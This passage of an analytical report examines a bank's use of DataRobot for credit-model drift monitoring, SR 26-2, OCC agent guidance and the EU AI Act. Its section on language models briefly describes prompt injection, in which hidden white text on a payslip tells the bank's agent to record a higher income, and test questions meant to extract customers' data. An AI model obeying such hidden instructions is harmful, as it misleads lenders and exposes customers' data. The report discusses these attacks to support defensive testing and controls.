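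Nguyen and colleagues designed a detector that responds more to harmful changes. It gave fewer false alarms overall, but on the credit default data it still raised an alarm every time with one of the two models they tested. They also showed mathematically why no detector that looks only at inputs can perfectly separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Their results apply only loosely to the bank, because they tested a newer type of pretrained model and did not include PSI. A lender might also regard a fall of 2.8 points as harmful. Still, the experiment gives the bank good reason to investigate a red status before concluding that the model needs replacing.

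### Exclusions and thresholds

By default, DataRobot tracks 25 features per deployment. The software chooses them unless the owner does, and customers who run the platform on their own servers can raise the limit to 200. If the loan model uses 60 features, 35 of them could drift without affecting the status.

Only a deployment's owners can change its drift settings. According to DataRobot, they can exclude a feature from the drift status, mark a feature as important regardless of its score, change the thresholds, and redefine "At Risk" and "Failing".

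Users can have good reasons to exclude a feature. If the bank raises its maximum loan from $20,000 to $30,000, loan amounts will drift for a known reason, and the status could stay red for months. Singh warns of alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore alerts or turn them off. With loan amounts excluded, the next red status would point to something new. The excluded feature stays on the chart as a grey dot, so a reviewer can see that someone has excluded it.

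The default PSI threshold is also open to question. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that rules of thumb for PSI are hard to justify statistically, while significance tests flag trivial changes in very large samples. A bank that knows how much its applicants vary from month to month can reasonably choose its own threshold.

But an owner can understand why a feature has drifted and still miss the harm it will cause. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that counts recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender checks everyone's credit for marketing, which adds an enquiry to every record. The owner may decide that the drift is harmless, since nobody has become more likely to default, and exclude the feature from monitoring. The model will still count the extra enquiry, overestimate people's risk and lead the bank to decline good customers.

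Changing a threshold can also hide a past problem, because DataRobot applies new drift and accuracy thresholds to a deployment's entire history. If the owner raises the drift threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 in June, April's drift score of 0.23 changes from "Failing" to healthy. Using one threshold throughout makes the months easier to compare, but an examiner who opens the chart in December won't see the warning that staff saw in April. The bank can keep its own record by exporting the charts every month and noting who changed each threshold and why. It could also require the model risk team to approve any exclusion or new threshold, since the owner may be the person who built the model.

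## Newer rules, generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, so an examiner who opens the loan model's drift chart that December can no longer judge the bank by SR 11-7. SR 26-2 is shorter and less demanding, and it does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or the AI agents that DataRobot now promotes. If the bank lends in the European Union, it will also have to follow the EU's AI Act.

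### What SR 26-2 changed

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 26-2 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it relies heavily on complex models or does business that community banks usually don't.

The agencies also state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. An examiner therefore can't fault the bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, but could act if the bank kept lending on a model it knew was broken. The OCC withdrew SR 11-7 and, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which had covered models like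 the bank's.

SR 26-2 ties the amount of work a model requires to its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model, measured for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose matters because a model that manages financial risk or meets a regulatory requirement generally carries more risk. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. For other models, the bank should also weigh inherent risk, which grows with complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data.

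DataRobot's importance levels resemble this scheme, though they leave out inherent risk. The bank could use them to record materiality if its model risk team, rather than the person who deploys the model, chose each level.

The agencies dropped the yearly review. The timing of validation now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and practical limits such as scarce data. Validation should still generally come before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if the bank limits that use or monitors the model more closely. The agencies also say the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure, but they kept effective challenge.

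The agencies ask for much the same monitoring as in 2011, and they suggest procedures for responding to problems. They don't specify a drift measure or threshold, so DataRobot's default threshold of 0.15 has no regulatory standing. The bank has to decide who investigates a red status, how quickly, and who can take the model out of use.

SR 26-2 describes an inventory as common industry practice for models in development or in use, and no longer mentions recently retired ones. The inventory should help the bank understand the risk of its models individually and together. If the bank registers its models with their training data, staff can use DataRobot's lineage records to look for models that depend on the same dataset. The records won't show that two datasets with different names came from the same credit bureau.

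The two sentences on documentation cover continuity of operations and tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions, but they omit the old standard that documentation should let a person unfamiliar with the model understand it. A bank could reasonably write less about a minor model than it did before. This slightly weakens the case for software that generates long reports and strengthens the case for keeping a good record of what the validators asked for and what the developers did about it.

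The guidance still covers vendor products. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but they describe validation as important and want banks to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. This advice may soon change again. In September 2026 the agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), and in November they extended the comment period.

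DataRobot's *Compliance documentation*, in a version from 8 September 2026, still offered the compliance report as help with "completing" SR 11-7, almost five months after the agencies withdrew it. The error doesn't affect the loan model's scores, charts or description, which a validator needs under both SR 11-7 and SR 26-2. But if the bank copies the outdated reference into its own policies, staff may keep doing a yearly review that the agencies no longer ask for. The reference could also mislead a bank that uses DataRobot's report template for language models, because SR 26-2 doesn't cover them.

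### Generative AI and agents in US banks

Suppose the bank wants an agent to read an applicant's payslips, fill in the income field, call the loan model and draft a reply. SR 26-2 still applies to the loan model, but its third footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out, so the bank still has to govern the agent but must work out how. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out the hardest cases themselves.

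The agencies promised in April to ask the industry "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, but they don't appear to have done so by early December. Meanwhile, the OCC acted alone and announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November. The term "super intelligence" comes from a recent executive order and here means artificial intelligence in general, not a system that surpasses people.

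The OCC (2026) says its framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the rest. The framework's main principle is that controls should grow with the consequences of failure, not the sophistication of the technology. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The bank's agent would therefore need tighter controls if it could send the reply than if it could only draft it.

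The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the controls that examiners may consider. Before deployment, a bank may document what an agent is for, what it must not do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. The OCC distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from one "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. Monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A bank may also adapt its validation methods to systems that can answer the same question differently each time, or that a vendor keeps updating.

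Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no requirements or expectations for banks. But in October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, citing unnamed sources, that US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. State-chartered banks face similar questions. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group published the questions, document requests and risk tiers that their examiners may use.

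### Tests and checks for language models

The bank can later compare the loan model's number with an outcome, but a language model produces text that may be wrong or offensive, or may reveal confidential information, in ways that drift charts don't measure. DataRobot offers tests for language models before they go into use and checks on their text afterwards.

The tests are better documented. According to DataRobot, customers can create, customise and run compliance tests in the "playground", an area for trying out language models. They then send the model to the "workshop", where they prepare custom models, and include a setting that identifies the set of tests. Once they add the model to the registry, its compliance report can show a validator the results next to the model's description, but only if the developer linked the tests.

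The bank might write 300 questions that try to get its agent to reveal another customer's details. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and at 10,000 questions a month it would make about 100 disclosures. This calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask, but someone trying to extract data will look for wording that the bank didn't test. The validators should therefore review the questions as well as the pass rate, and add questions of their own.

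Checks during use are called moderation. In its press release of 2 July 2026, DataRobot (2026) says its software evaluates every input and output in real time and blocks unsafe responses. The problems it lists include bias, toxicity, leaks of personal information, hallucinations (confident statements that are false) and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, an applicant could add a line in white type to a payslip, telling the bank's agent to record a higher income.

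DataRobot says the checks catch these problems "as they occur", but gives no error rates. When problems are rare, even a low error rate can mean that most blocked replies are harmless. Suppose 20 of the agent's 10,000 monthly replies contain another customer's details, and a check catches 95% of leaks while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless replies. It would stop 19 leaks, miss one and block about 100 harmless replies. Staff reviewing the blocked replies would find a real leak in fewer than one in six. The bank would have to measure both rates on its own replies before it could choose a sensible setting.

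Moderation also does little to stop an agent that writes acceptable text but takes the wrong action. If the agent misreads a monthly income as an annual one, its reply will still be polite, but the bank may decline a good customer. The bank could catch such errors by comparing a sample of extracted incomes with the original payslips.

### Governing agents

In the same press release, DataRobot describes governance at three layers. The first includes moderation and a registry with versions, approvals and role-based access. The second, IT governance, gives each agent its own identity and permissions instead of an employee's login. The third covers infrastructure, with gateways and usage policies that mainly control cost.

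Separate identities are probably the most useful of these for the bank. If the agent used a loan officer's login, it could do whatever the officer could, including overriding a decision, and the records would show the officer's name. If the agent had its own identity, the bank could let it read applications and call the loan model but not approve loans or change account details. These limits would still hold if the language model followed a hidden instruction, provided the bank set them narrowly. They wouldn't stop the agent from misusing a permission it needs, for example by reading the wrong applicant's file.

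DataRobot makes a broader claim that its policies, lineage and compliance documentation apply wherever agents run and "whoever built them". This seems to conflict with how it treats other models. According to its documentation, the compliance report excludes external models, and approval policies apply only to deployments on the platform. DataRobot may have built something different for agents, but its press release doesn't explain how it would work. A bank with agents from several vendors should ask for a demonstration on an agent that DataRobot didn't build.

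DataRobot also promises that "only compliant agents reach production". An agent can be approved because a reviewer accepted it, or because the review timed out under a policy that approves by default. A reviewer's approval is evidence of compliance only with the requirements the reviewer checked.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

Suppose the bank opens a branch in Dublin and uses the loan model there. The AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. A model that scores only companies is not in this category.

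The high-risk rules for credit scoring are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new date for credit assessment is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Dublin branch may have duties before then if it lets customers talk to an agent, because the rule on telling customers about chatbots still applied from August 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

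Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume that it meets the matching requirements of the Act. But according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

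The Act divides most duties between a system's provider, who develops it, and its deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds the loan model on DataRobot's platform and uses it under its own name would normally be both. If the bank bought a finished model from a fintech firm, that firm would be the provider. In either case, DataRobot would be a supplier and would have to give the provider the information and technical access it needs under a written agreement.

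| Duty under the Act | DataRobot tools that help | What remains for the provider | What remains for the bank as deployer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation | Compliance report, registry, lineage | Explain the purpose, risks, data choices, oversight and security, and keep the file current | Use the model as its instructions direct |
| Logging | Monitoring records, association IDs, deployment history | Design the whole system to record relevant events automatically | Keep the logs it controls, generally for at least six months |
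| Human oversight | Humility rules, approval of changes | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system | Assign people with training, competence and authority |
| Post-market monitoring | Drift, accuracy and fairness tracking, alerts | Write a monitoring plan, analyse the results, correct faults and report serious incidents | Watch the model in use and tell the provider about risks |

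The tools cover technical documentation best, because the software already has the model's settings and test results. They help less with logging. A drift chart summarises hundreds of applications, but someone investigating a complaint needs to know what the model received about one applicant, what it returned, and whether a loan officer changed the decision. The lending system holds part of that record, so the bank has to combine its data with DataRobot's.

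Software can do least to meet the duty of human oversight. DataRobot's approval policies control changes to the model, not decisions about applicants. A humility rule can send an unusual application to an analyst, but under the Act the people in charge are also expected to know the system's limits and avoid trusting it too readily. A loan officer with two minutes per application and no authority to override the model would not meet that standard, however many cases the software referred.

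The Act requires a post-market monitoring plan, which describes how the provider will collect and analyse evidence about the system for as long as it is in use. DataRobot's similarly named "monitoring plan" is a checklist of deployment settings, which the bank could cite in the required plan. DataRobot's fairness tests would also be relevant, but lenders often lack the data about protected features that the tests need. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which may help.

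The tools do not cover some of the Act's duties. The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and must assess the model's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The provider must also carry out a conformity assessment and sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring the provider does this assessment itself, so a generated report that nobody read critically could go into the file that supports the declaration without any outside review.

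### DataRobot's claims of alignment

DataRobot has publicly backed the Act for years. While it was still a proposal, Gragousian (2022), then DataRobot's director of AI governance, warned in *How businesses should respond to the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* that businesses that failed to plan could break the rules. DataRobot sells tools for such planning. In March 2024, after the European Parliament voted for the Act, the company said it was "proud to support" it and called its own governance tools "best-in-class" (DataRobot, 2024).

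DataRobot goes further in its July 2026 press release, promising "continuous alignment" with the AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It doesn't define the phrase or describe a test for it. The Act's high-risk rules don't yet apply to credit scoring and most of the standards are unfinished, so a product has few detailed requirements to align with. Many of the duties also concern what the provider and the bank do, so a bank that runs DataRobot's software but has no trained reviewers or working plan would not be ready for the Act.

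The NIST framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify products against it. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. DataRobot's monitoring helps with measuring, and its registry and approvals help with governing. Mapping involves working out who a system could affect and how. For the loan model, that includes people who never appear in the data because the bank turned them down.

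In February 2024, DataRobot (2024) announced that it had joined NIST's US AI Safety Institute Consortium as a founding member. NIST (2024) described the consortium as bringing together industry, academia, civil society and government to work on measuring AI's capabilities, limitations and impacts. Membership shows that DataRobot agreed to take part in this work, not that NIST examined its software, though buyers could mistake it for an endorsement. DataRobot's *AI Policy* (2025) sets ethics and usage requirements that customers must follow, so it is not evidence about the product either.

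In its July press release, DataRobot also says that "leading analyst coverage" has recognised it for reliable deployment, continuous monitoring and strict governance, and has found that the big cloud providers struggle to enforce consistent governance outside their own platforms. The release doesn't name the analysts or their reports, so a buyer can't tell what they measured. Market analysts often base their comparisons on features, strategy and customer interviews, and many sell services to the companies they rate. A bank that wants to rely on such a rating should get the full report, check for commercial ties, and find out whether anyone measured how often the moderation checks fail.
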